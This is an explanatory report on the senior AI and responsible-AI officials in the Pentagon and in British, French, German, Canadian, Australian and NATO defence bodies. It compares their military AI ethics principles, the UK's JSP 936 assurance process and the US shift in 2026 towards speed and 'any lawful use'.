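# Chief AI officers and responsible AI officers in the US and allied defence ministries

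## Which posts exist and who has held them

Since 2018, the defence ministries of the United States and several of its allies have created senior posts to bring artificial intelligence into their armed forces. Some have also appointed officials to make sure the forces use it responsibly. Titles differ between ministries and change often. The Pentagon put its AI office under a different official in August 2025 and renamed it in November 2026. There is also disagreement about what the posts are for. One view is that military AI needs its own ethics principles and named officers to apply them. US policy since January 2026 is that existing law sets sufficient limits and that moving too slowly is the greater danger.

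A chief AI officer, whatever the exact title, is the senior official who has to get AI built, bought and used across a ministry. A responsible AI officer has to make sure people develop and use it in line with law, ethics principles and ministry policy. Guidance from Australia's Department of Finance (2025) separates the two jobs in the country's civil service. Under it, a chief AI officer is accountable for "driving adoption and engagement with AI", while an "accountable official" carries out the AI policy, answers for high-risk uses and focuses on governance and risk.

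One person can hold both jobs, and some agencies prefer this. According to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the Chief AI Officer deadline*, IP Australia, the patents and trade marks agency, gave both to a deputy director general because it did not want to set adoption against governance. The finance department allows this in smaller agencies but prefers to separate the roles. It has warned anyone doing both to manage the tension of being "both advocate and guardian".

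Outside ethics advisers are neither chief AI officers nor responsible AI officers. They usually sit on a panel, give an opinion when a ministry asks for one, and have no power to stop a programme. One well-known panel is the Defense Innovation Board, whose technology executives and academics drafted the Pentagon's AI ethics principles in 2019.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone whose pilot picks each target does not qualify, however much software helps it fly, and neither does a program that suggests targets for an officer to approve. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban them. Much of what AI chiefs run, including office chatbots and data platforms, has little to do with autonomous weapons.

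| Country | Post | Reporting line | Holders and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Director, Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Chief information officer, later the deputy secretary | Jack Shanahan (2018–20); Nand Mulchandani (acting, 2020); Michael Groen (2020–22) |
| US | Chief digital and AI officer; since November 2026, head of the Super Intelligence Office | Deputy secretary; since August 2025, under secretary for research and engineering | John Sherman (acting, 2022); Craig Martell (2022–early 2024); Radha Plumb (April 2024–January 2025); Douglas Matty (April–December 2025); Andrew Mapes (acting, December 2025–January 2026); Cameron Stanley (since January 2026) |
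| US | Chief of responsible AI | Within the central AI office | Alka Patel (early 2020–October 2021); Diane Staheli (from mid-2022); Matthew Kuan Johnson (acting, then chief by July 2025); present status unconfirmed |
| UK | Chief digital and information officer | National Armaments Director Group | Charles Forte (2018–June 2026); Claire Fry (interim, June–September 2026); Dan Rodenhurst (from September 2026) |
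| UK | Chief AI and data officer | Not confirmed | Advertised March 2026; no appointee known |
| UK | Head, Defence AI Centre | Three parent bodies in 2022; ministry's digital function by November 2025 | David Rowland (in post 2022 and 2023); Rachel Singleton (in post September 2025) |
| UK | Responsible AI senior officers | Each within a defence organisation | One in each major organisation by 2025 |
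| France | Director, defence AI agency (AMIAD) | Minister of the armed forces | Bertrand Rondepierre (first director, from 2024) |
| Germany | No single post confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Canada | Assistant deputy minister (digital services) and defence chief digital officer | Deputy minister | Ross Ermel (since May 2024) |
| Australia | Chief data integration officer | Not confirmed | Paul Robards (in post 2024 and 2026) |
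| Australia | Executive director, Defence AI Centre | Defence Data and AI Board oversees the centre's results | Mike Moroney (since October 2025) |
| NATO | Data and AI Review Board (a committee) | Assistant secretary general | National representatives |

### United States

The Pentagon set up its first central AI office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), in 2018. Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general, led it until 2020. Nand Mulchandani, a former software executive, filled in for some months until Michael Groen, a Marine lieutenant general, took over that October.

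In 2022 the Pentagon folded the JAIC into a larger body, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), whose head was also known as the CDAO. The merger also brought in the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's staff and a data analytics program called Advana, according to CDAO's *Organization*. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer, temporarily ran the new office until Craig Martell arrived from the technology industry. Martell resigned in early 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. Radha Plumb, a specialist in defence acquisition, held the post from April 2024 to January 2025. The office then had no permanent head until April 2025, when Douglas Matty, who had spent 30 years as an Army officer, took over.

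Matty inherited an office that was losing people fast. Those who had left by spring 2025 included the deputy for mission analytics, the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance, the deputy for advanced command and control, and the director of the Defense Digital Service along with her team. One official told DefenseScoop that the organisation was "clearly in crisis", with staff leaving through the Trump administration's workforce cuts or by choice. A defence official responded that many of the changes would "align human capital to organizational functions".

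Emil Michael, who became under secretary for research and engineering in May 2025, gave another explanation. "Because it wasn't moving to capability, a lot of the good talent left," he said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon AI chief departing to work on Golden Dome effort*. He added that private-sector pay made it very hard to rebuild. That may well be true of some engineers, but it leaves out the government's own programme of cuts.

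By then Michael oversaw the office. CDAO (2025) announced that the deputy secretary had placed it under research and engineering on 14 August to "accelerate Department-wide AI transformation". Until then its head had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Some analysts warned that the extra layer of management could sideline the AI work, as Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) recounts, while Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, argued that the change let the office move much faster. He can point to GenAI.mil, which puts commercial chatbots on the desktops of most of the workforce. It went live in December 2025 and passed a million users in 2026. But one launch four months after the reorganisation is weak evidence that the new reporting line helped, because the work could have started earlier.

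Matty left after eight months, in December 2025, for Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system. Mapes ran the office until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named Cameron Stanley on 12 January 2026. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services, MeriTalk reported, and had earlier led Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply AI to military intelligence. The appointment came with a wider reorganisation, the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, which grouped the AI office with the research agency DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and others under Michael as chief technology officer. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department; Congress has not changed the legal name.) In February Stanley also became the senior official for applied AI, one of six technology areas to which the Pentagon had assigned a single accountable leader, according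 to CDO Magazine.

Stanley was still the Pentagon's chief AI officer in March 2026, when RNZ published *Pentagon's new AI chief has shared white supremacist, misogynist content* (2026). The "AI chief" in the headline was Gavin Kliger, a computer scientist who had worked on Elon Musk's overhaul of the government. The Pentagon had made him chief data officer, responsible for the "day-to-day alignment and execution" of its AI projects.

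The Pentagon's responsible AI chiefs are harder to trace. Alka Patel, the first, joined the JAIC in early 2020, soon after the Pentagon adopted its ethics principles, and left after 20 months. The Pentagon took nearly nine months to fill the post again, with Diane Staheli of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*. Matthew Kuan Johnson, who has a doctorate in philosophy from Cambridge, followed her. Potomac Officers Club's undated *Acting Chief of Responsible AI (RAI)* lists him as acting chief, and CDAO's *Matthew Johnson Biography* (July 2025) lists him as chief.

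Johnson's biography on the National Cryptologic Foundation's page *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson* uses the name "Department of War", so he was still in the post after the administration began using that name in September 2025. By then his job had grown to include AI assurance (gathering evidence on how far an AI system can be trusted for a given use), along with policy on generative AI and "red teaming" of the most advanced models, in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

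It is unclear whether anyone holds the post now. An organisation chart from February 2025 (CDAO, 2025) shows a responsible AI unit, apparently under the deputy for policy. By the second half of 2026, the office's public list of leaders, CDAO's *Leadership*, had nine names and no chief of responsible AI. The list included the deputy for policy, Kaleb Redden. According to his biography there, his team focuses on driving the adoption of data and AI. The list was probably incomplete, because it also had no chief data officer, a post the Pentagon had filled in March. The Pentagon has not announced the end of the responsible AI post or named anyone to it since Johnson.

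The public list has since shrunk to two. On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a September executive order in which President Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Programmes and partnerships would continue uninterrupted, according to the release carried in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Stanley called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going". The order did not change the regulations on AI, and the new name does not mark a technical milestone.

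The redesigned website that came with the new name gives the public less information about who works at the organization. When Vincent (2026) was reporting *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, only Stanley and Mapes remained on the leadership page. She asked the Pentagon who else worked there, and in particular about the director of the Maven Smart System, the command and intelligence software that grew out of Project Maven. An anonymous source had told her that Colonel Molly Solsbury, appointed in August, no longer ran it and that several other senior jobs were vacant.

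Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, told Vincent that reorganising is normal. "But who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail," he said. A former military official said that without transparency there was a real risk that people would misuse or misapply AI. Both wanted Congress, suppliers and the troops who rely on these tools to be able to find out who is responsible for them.

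Pentagon spokespersons did not dispute this. They declined to confirm who directed Maven, would not describe the other senior positions, and did not provide a new organisation chart. They gave Vincent no reason for removing the names. The reason may be ordinary, such as an unfinished website or unfilled jobs, but as of December 2026 an outsider can identify only two people in the office that leads AI across the US military.

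### United Kingdom

The UK at first divided responsibility for defence AI. The Ministry of Defence wrote in its 2022 strategy, "There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence." The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team in head office, set the rules for developing and using AI, while the Defence AI Centre handled research and technical questions.

The ministry's digital organisation, science laboratory and equipment-buying arm set up the centre together. Government planners proposed it in 2021 and it started work in 2022, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*. Air Commodore David Rowland was its chief when Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* (2022) announced that it was running, and he still held the job in 2023, when Desider interviewed him for *The evolving intersection of AI and cyber for Defence*. Commodore Rachel Singleton,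 a naval officer who had started out as a software engineer, was head by September 2025. That month, the speaker list for the London arms fair DSEI, *Commodore Rachel Singleton MBE*, placed her in Cyber and Specialist Operations Command. Two months later, the UK Ministry of Defence (2025) described the centre as part of its digital function, inside the new National Armaments Director Group.

In March 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence advertised for a chief AI and data officer at £185,000 a year, a post that comes much closer to putting one person in charge of AI. The officer would direct the Defence AI Centre, oversee the whole AI portfolio and be responsible for achieving the ministry's aims for AI. The job advert, *Chief Artificial Intelligence & Data Officer*, also lists setting mandatory standards for AI, holding the people who build and use it to account, and keeping governance in line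 with policy and ethics. The holder would therefore be an advocate for AI and, in part, a guardian, the combination that Australia's finance department warns about. Applications closed on 29 March, and the ministry does not appear to have announced who got the job.

Dan Rodenhurst became the UK Ministry of Defence's chief digital and information officer in September 2026. He succeeded Charles Forte, who retired in June after eight years, and Claire Fry filled the post in the interim. Rodenhurst leads more than 3,000 specialists and sits on the ministry's executive committee, according to the ministry's *NAD Group appoints new Chief Digital and Information Officer*, and his teams are responsible for developing the Defence AI Centre. They also work on Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery), which Defence Secretary John Healey and the ministry's most senior officials presented to staff that June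 in a letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). In it they promise a new strategic approach to AI, so the division of labour from 2022 may not last.

Each major UK defence organisation has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to answer for its use of AI, according to West's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The UK therefore has a network of responsible AI officers, whereas the US had one chief with a division under him.

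### France and Germany

France's ministerial agency for defence AI, AMIAD, began work in 2024 under its first director, Bertrand Rondepierre, an armaments engineer who had worked at Google. It reports directly to the minister of the armed forces. The director does the job of a chief AI officer, and the role is unusually hands-on because the agency's own engineers build systems for the forces. A separate defence ethics committee, which Florence Parly set up in 2020 when she was minister, advises the minister on ethics. It has civilian and military members and no authority over AMIAD's projects.

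Germany's arrangements are the hardest to determine. Corinium Intelligence's *CDAO Defence UK* lists Colonel Michael Jäger as the German ministry's speaker at a 2026 conference for defence data and AI chiefs. His title covers policy, planning and procurement for cyber and information systems, but does not mention AI. That would fit a ministry that treats AI as part of its information technology work, but a speaker list cannot show whether a more senior official is responsible for AI, or whether Germany has a single AI post at all.

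### Canada and Australia

Canada published its first defence AI strategy on 7 March 2024, according to the Department of National Defence's *DM/CDS Message* (2024). The department's *Line of Effort 1* considers the American, British and Australian centres and concludes that Canada needs "an AI Centre of its own". Canada established the centre that summer. It gives guidance, keeps an inventory of AI projects and promotes responsible use, so it does some of the work of both a chief AI officer and a responsible AI officer. The department's *Enabling the Defence Team for an AI-driven future* (2026) describes the centre but does not name a head.

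Nobody in Canada's Department of National Defence has the title of chief AI officer, but the function exists. The most senior official with AI in his remit is Ross Ermel, assistant deputy minister for digital services and defence chief digital officer since 1 May 2024. The department's biography of him, *Assistant Deputy Minister (Digital Services Group)*, lists AI among many responsibilities, including cyber security, data and information management. At a lower level, Lidia Korczynska was the director leading data and AI activities in February 2026, according to the programme of the *AI in Defence Conference*.

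Australia's Defence AI Centre dates from July 2024, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Supporting decision advantage with the Defence AI Centre*. The Canadian strategy gives 2018, but the Australian government is the better authority on its own centre. Paul Robards, the department's chief data integration officer, launched the centre and was still in that post when he appeared on Defence Connect's podcast *From hardware to algorithms* in 2026. Mike Moroney has run the centre as executive director since 13 October 2025. He spent 23 years in the Royal Australian Air Force, where his work included promoting responsible AI practices, according to Defence IQ's *Mike Moroney* (2025).

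In Australian defence, a small central hub coordinates while the services and corporate branches develop their own systems, and a Defence Data and AI Board oversees the results. The hub has also trained senior leaders as "accountable officers", which suggests that Australian defence, like the UK, is spreading the responsible AI role across the organisation. *Defence's new 'hub and spoke' AI centre* reports that the department's responsible AI policy deviates from the rest of the public service's, so the civil service's pairing of chief AI officer and accountable official may not apply there.

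### NATO

NATO gave its responsible AI work to a committee, the Data and AI Review Board. Allied defence ministers created the board in October 2022, with a representative from each member country, to turn the alliance's principles for responsible use into practical standards. The assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, then David van Weel, oversaw it. Member countries own most of the weapons and software, and their ministries decide whether to follow the board's standards.

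NATO has at least one named official working on AI adoption. Corinium Intelligence listed Lieutenant Colonel Amanda Gustave among its 2026 speakers as NATO's chief data officer and the lead of its Maven task force. She ranks well below the national AI chiefs, so she more likely runs a programme than sets policy for the alliance.

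## The case for ethics principles and named responsible officers

The Pentagon, NATO and the UK Ministry of Defence each published ethics principles for military AI between 2020 and 2022. Officials who favour such principles, and named officers to apply them, argue that commanders, allies and the public will trust a system more readily if they know what its makers had to prove and who is responsible for it. They also argue that clear rules let the forces adopt AI faster.

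Supporters also argue that ethics principles and named officers can speed up adoption, because projects stall when nobody knows what evidence would be enough to approve them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a US paper, attributes slow adoption at the Pentagon partly to uncertainty over testing, assurance and requirements. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, says that responsible AI processes remove hesitancy and help decision-makers move faster, and that teams who think about ethics early can deal with problems before these block a project. *The UK's AI Principles*, a training page for developers that the ministry's science laboratory helped to make, calls this a "selling point". In Australia, Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts wanted people to resolve ethical and legal issues "at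 the same pace that the technology is developed", according to the Australian Department of Defence (2021).

The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record officials telling their outside ethics panel that "Responsible AI is not free". The officials needed to budget for training, skills, technical assurance and talks with other countries.

The British government still holds this position, although the US turned away from it in January 2026. In October 2026, Uma Kumaran told an MP on behalf of the Foreign Office that the UK promotes "safe, legal and ethical" military AI and works with NATO allies on responsible use (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

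### The principles side by side

The Pentagon adopted five AI ethics principles in February 2020. NATO followed with six in October 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence with five in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022.

| Subject | Pentagon (2020) | NATO (2021) | UK (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying the law | No separate principle | Lawfulness | No separate principle |
| Human responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
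| Understanding the system | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| Bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Working as intended | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Switching a system off | Governable | Governability | No separate principle |
| Effects on people | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-centricity |

NATO's list of principles follows the Pentagon's closely. Both require a system to have explicit, well-defined uses and to pass tests for those uses throughout its life. Both also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's traceability principle goes a little further than its counterparts by calling for auditable methods, data sources and documentation. NATO's main addition is lawfulness, which covers international humanitarian law and human rights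 law.

The UK's most distinctive principle is human-centricity, which requires teams to assess a system's good and bad effects on people over its whole life. The UK's principle on bias also covers unintended harm, including harm that appears after a system learns, changes or moves to a new use. The UK list has no equivalent of governability.

Some of these gaps matter less than they seem to, because the Pentagon and the UK ministry were bound by the law anyway, and JSP 936 separately directs British organisations to halt a system whose ethical risks are unacceptable. Human-centricity is a more substantial difference. On the wording alone, a British team would have to list the civilians its system might affect, whereas an American team could satisfy all five Pentagon principles without doing so.

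Australia started with a method rather than a list of principles. In 2019, 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra to discuss ethical AI in defence. Participants observed that existing principles varied and could contradict one another. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed five "facets" for project teams to consider: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The facets cover 20 topics, such as whether a system can recognise a surrender or a protected symbol like the red cross. The method also includes a checklist, a matrix for recording risks and, for larger programmes whose ethical risk passes a set threshold, a legal and ethical assurance plan that the contractor must write.

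The department released the method in February 2021 but did not adopt it as an official position. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Case Study* describes how researchers then tried it on an imaginary command system in which one operator would manage several uncrewed vehicles. Because the system was imaginary, the exercise could show whether people could use the method's questions, but not whether the answers would change a real programme.

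The Australian Department of Defence published its official principles in March 2026, in *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026). They resemble the British principles and cover accountability, bias and harm mitigation, explainability, human-centricity, and reliability and security. The policy separately requires compliance with the law, including legal reviews of new weapons. Australia was already committed to these reviews, as Devitt and Copeland (2021) noted in *Australia’s approach to AI governance in security and Defence*.

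The Australian policy also defines the accountable officer more precisely than earlier descriptions of the role. Each AI capability has one official who is accountable for it at its current stage, such as purchase or service. That official must document and accept its risks, limitations and controls, and pass this information on to their successor. A British RAISO, by contrast, is accountable for the processes of a whole organisation. The Australian arrangement should make it easier to find the person responsible for a particular system. But the department does not have to publish anything about how well the policy works, and Australia's signals intelligence agency follows a separate framework.

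France, Germany and Canada endorsed NATO's principles when allied defence ministers adopted them. France already had some of its own. In April 2019 Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, committed the country to respect for international law, sufficient human control and the continuing responsibility of commanders. France's 18-member defence ethics committee has since given opinions on technologically enhanced soldiers and on autonomy in weapons. Those opinions deal with broad policy questions, so the committee cannot do the job of a responsible AI officer.

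Neither Canada nor Germany has a well-known list of defence AI principles like the British or American one, though Canada's 2024 defence AI strategy makes ethics and trust one of its lines of work. Airbus and a Fraunhofer research institute, rather than the defence ministry, set up the best-known German forum on the subject in 2019 to discuss the responsible use of technology in the fighter programme that Germany was planning with France and Spain.

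### How the Pentagon turned principles into tasks

A principle such as "traceable" is too general for an engineer to act on. The Pentagon responded with the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed in June 2022. It divides the work into six areas: governance, troops' trust in AI, the development and purchase of AI, the approval of military requirements, cooperation with outsiders, and the workforce. Within these it sets 64 lines of effort, each with a responsible office and a rough timetable. The Pentagon's responsible AI staff could coordinate and advise, but much of the plan had to be carried out by offices that did not report to them.

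The strategy also called for a toolkit, which the responsible AI team released in November 2023. A project team works through it online from the first idea to use in the field. The team identifies the ethical concerns its system raises, turns them into testable requirements, looks for ways to reduce the risks, and checks whether it has met the requirements. It keeps a record throughout and monitors the system after release. For a program that predicts when helicopter parts will fail, "reliable" might become a maximum rate of missed failures, with a named person to check it every month.

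The toolkit was voluntary, which made it easy to introduce, but teams in a hurry could ignore it, and they may have needed it most.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* describes a related approach. A team states explicit claims about its system and attaches evidence for each, such as the origin of the training data or cybersecurity test reports. The team keeps this file up to date while the system is in service, so a commander has the evidence ready when a decision is due.

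### A targeting aid under British policy

The UK made its process compulsory. An Army team might want software that scans drone video, marks vehicles that may be enemy armour and suggests them to an officer as targets. The UK policy, JSP 936, would apply even though the software is not an autonomous weapon, because the policy covers both object recognition in surveillance and tools that support decisions.

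The team begins by taking legal advice and assessing the ethical risks. It must identify everyone the aid could affect, including operators, civilians and the people it might mark as targets, and weigh the effects on each group. It must also set out where humans are involved and who is accountable in each setting where the Army plans to use the aid.

The assessment produces a risk rating, based on how likely a harm is and how serious it would be, that determines who must approve the project. The Army can deal with a minor or moderate risk itself. A major risk goes to a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments. A critical risk goes to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to a minister. Because the ministry gives special attention to AI that contributes to the use of force, the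 team must also refer the aid to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit if the risk is high enough.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the rating measures the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. A team might assume that officers will carefully check each suggestion, even at three in the morning with forty vehicles on the screen. It could then rate the aid's risk as moderate, and nobody outside the Army would have to approve it.

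Next the team builds and tests the aid. They need one dataset for training, another for their own tests and a third for a separate group to verify the result. If the team trained the aid on footage of open country, the testers have to check how it performs at the limits of those conditions and beyond them, for example in a town or in snow.

The official in charge of the project must tell the Army's RAISO about the aid if its risk is medium or high. The RAISO makes sure the project has proper assurance. If commanders want the aid before the testers have finished, the RAISO must also ensure that somebody identifies and manages the risk of using it early. If another part of the ministry developed the aid, that part's RAISO checks that the Army has set up clear accountability before the handover. The Army's RAISO must then understand and accept the risk of using it.

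Each year the Army's executive board sends the second permanent secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, supported by evidence that an auditor could examine. The statement covers all of the Army's AI, including the aid. If the aid mistakes tractors for tanks more often than its limits allow, the Army must take it out of use until officials at the right level have reviewed it.

The UK Ministry of Defence has no list of forbidden systems for teams to consult. It holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It accepts that some ideas may be impossible to deliver ethically but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could find an acceptable way. This is a sensible approach to a technology that changes quickly, but it relies heavily on the people in the process, since the policy can only stop a bad project if one of them is willing to refuse it.

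It is also unclear how firmly the rules bind. JSP 936 distinguishes between what teams "must" and "should" do. Yet its cover note calls the policy "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were unfinished in November 2024. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement are told to understand the risk and plan how to comply later.

### What the RAISOs reported

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork*, published in October 2025, less than a year after the policy, is the first public account of how this works. It summarises statements from the RAISOs. Seventeen organisations had these officers, from the Army, Navy and Air Force to the Oil and Pipeline Agency and Sheffield Forgemasters, a state-owned steelmaker. A minority were not yet using AI.

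Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and most had a good understanding of where they were using AI. Several had built JSP 936's requirements into their existing checks, as the ministry had asked, and some had adapted the central assurance framework to their own work. Some had also begun to appoint working-level responsible AI officers, who pass on guidance, report incidents and escalate problems to the RAISO. The ministry regards this as a model for others.

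Even so, the ministry describes implementation as "at a formative stage". The main problem, which came up in every statement, was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. Many RAISOs had relied on experts who helped them alongside their main jobs, and the larger organisations will need dedicated teams. Buying AI was also difficult because contract terms were inconsistent and some organisations lacked the expertise to judge what suppliers offered.

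The shortage of specialists matters because the RAISO role, as the ministry has designed it, depends on their evidence. RAISOs make sure that an organisation has the right processes, that staff get training and that serious concerns reach somebody senior. They do not test or certify AI systems, and they are not responsible for putting them into operation. The shortage is hard to reconcile with the ministry's conclusion that "the level of governance matches the level of AI activity". That may be true of an organisation with a few office tools, but it seems less likely in one that is bringing in AI for combat while still looking for people who can assess it.

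The ministry says that JSP 936 has enabled teams to take projects forward "with greater confidence" and has helped suppliers understand what the ministry wants, as supporters of the approach predicted. But the ministry names no project that moved faster and does not compare approval times before and after the policy. The Army warned that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic", which suggests that some of its staff worry it could slow projects down.

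### Scrutiny from outside

The ministry was reporting on itself, and it published a summary of the statements without the evidence behind them. It did not say how many systems were changed, delayed or stopped because of ethical concerns, so outsiders cannot tell whether the RAISOs have altered any project. They may well have, since a change made early in a design would not make the news. The ministry also promised to act on the report's "recommendations" but did not list them, so it will be difficult to check whether it has.

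The ministry would answer that this was a snapshot of how well its organisations were applying the policy, not an assessment of the wider effects of AI. It can also point to the auditable evidence that each statement needs, and to the outside advice it gets from its AI Ethics Advisory Panel. The panel dates from 2021 and had met ten times by the time of the report. Its members come from defence, universities, industry and civil society, and include critics. It helped to write the 2022 principles and has reviewed draft policies and real cases. In May 2024 the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency were due to brief it on how they were putting the new policy into practice.

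The panel is a real check on policy, particularly because the ministry has published minutes of the panel's meetings, but it is a much weaker check on individual systems. Like other outside advisers, it cannot stop a programme, and with ten meetings in about four years it could look at only a small sample of the work of 17 organisations.

The second part of JSP 936, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is also not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page that accompanies the ministry's training cards on AI ethics. It is one of the most important documents because the toolkit guides the ratings that determine whether a project goes to a minister or stays with the organisation that wants it. Security may justify withholding some of the examples, but it is less clear why the whole method should be secret. The Defence AI Centre has been more open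 with the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, a guide to developing AI in line with JSP 936. The law firm Burges Salmon says the handbook gives suppliers an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects.

Critics want more than guidance. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and for openness about how the government puts its policies into practice. The call for openness is the stronger point, because JSP 936 already formally requires a good deal of testing, but the public cannot find out which organisations meet the requirements and which are still planning to.

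The officers' workload is also growing. Cole and Wilkinson report that the UK plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. In August 2026 the UK also gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. Under JSP 936, a RAISO must be satisfied that foreign AI and data meet British policy before the forces use them. Assessing data that another country collected during a war could be one of the hardest judgements these officers have had to make, and it requires specialists who were already scarce in 2025.

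A second report would show whether the ministry has found them. The ministry does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, although its organisations are still required to produce their annual statements.

A freedom of information reply that November showed that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). This is largely consistent with JSP 936, which excludes common office assistants when the risk is low and makes users responsible for checking the output. When AI does fall under the policy, staff must state in the document that they used it, but the rule does not require a central count. Policy papers can still influence decisions about weapons or war, and the ministry relies on whoever writes them to catch any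 chatbot errors. The reply concerned only documents, so it is not evidence that the ministry has lost track of the AI in its weapons or intelligence systems.

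## The case for speed and any lawful use

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's opposing policy in a six-page memo on 9 January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. He called for an "AI-first" force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins".

Supporters of this position argue first that slow approval helps rivals. Commercial models improve within months, so a force that takes two years to approve one may go to war with a worse tool than its enemy has. Delay can lead to deaths, just as a faulty system can, but nobody investigates the deaths that a better tool would have prevented. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), which the Pentagon's AI chief gave to a House subcommittee in May, includes an estimate that China has invested $150–300 billion in the energy and computing behind AI, compared with tens of billions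 in coordinated US federal spending. That comparison leaves out private companies, which Stanley says spent over $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

Supporters can also argue that American forces already have enough rules, because the law of armed conflict, the Constitution and acts of Congress apply whether or not a soldier uses AI. On this view, an ethics principle adds paperwork if it repeats the law, and lets officials forbid what Congress has allowed if it goes further. Hegseth did not make this argument explicitly, but it is the best justification for a policy whose only stated limit on use is that it be lawful.

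The last argument in the case is that suppliers should not decide which lawful uses a military may pursue. Voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's board, and a military with ten suppliers could face ten different lists of forbidden uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

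### What Hegseth ordered

Hegseth dealt with responsible AI in one paragraph, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He asked that models have no ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and that they come without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Both are conditions on the product and its supplier. The paragraph doesn't mention the duties that the Pentagon's 2020 ethics principles put on its own staff, such as testing a system for its intended use, so a model could meet Hegseth's definition and still mistake a bus for a missile launcher.

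He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. (Some press reports name a different official.) The clause overrides the supplier's list of forbidden uses, so the military and its lawyers decide how to use the model, subject to the courts. The clause changes only the contract, so a model trained to refuse certain requests will go on refusing them until somebody retrains or replaces it.

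The CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying AI. Hegseth did not define objectivity. A benchmark needs agreed right answers, which are harder for testers to find for questions about the causes of a war than for questions about the range of a missile.

Hegseth's most contentious judgment was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how reliably a system pursues the goals its makers intended. Hegseth did not define the word, and because the passage is about delay, he could conceivably have meant agreement between offices. The more natural reading is that he wants the forces to field systems that may not do quite what their users want, because he thinks waiting is worse. That is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts travel orders, but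 whether it is reasonable for software that helps to choose targets depends on how often the software fails and what happens when it does, and Hegseth estimated neither.

Several of his orders put this judgment into practice. The CDAO must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and the ability to do so is another primary criterion for buying. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, must run a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that does not come from statute. Hegseth lists contracting and data sharing as possible blockers, as well as "test and evaluation and certification". The ethics principles are department policy rather than statute, so the board could in theory waive requirements based on them.

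A good argument for such a board is that bureaucracies accumulate rules whose purpose nobody remembers, and somebody should be able to lift them. But Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may not learn whether it has waived a redundant form or a safety test.

The incentives also favour speed. The CDAO must measure how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but Hegseth did not ask anyone to report how often a system is wrong. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. An office that refuses the CDAO's request for data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

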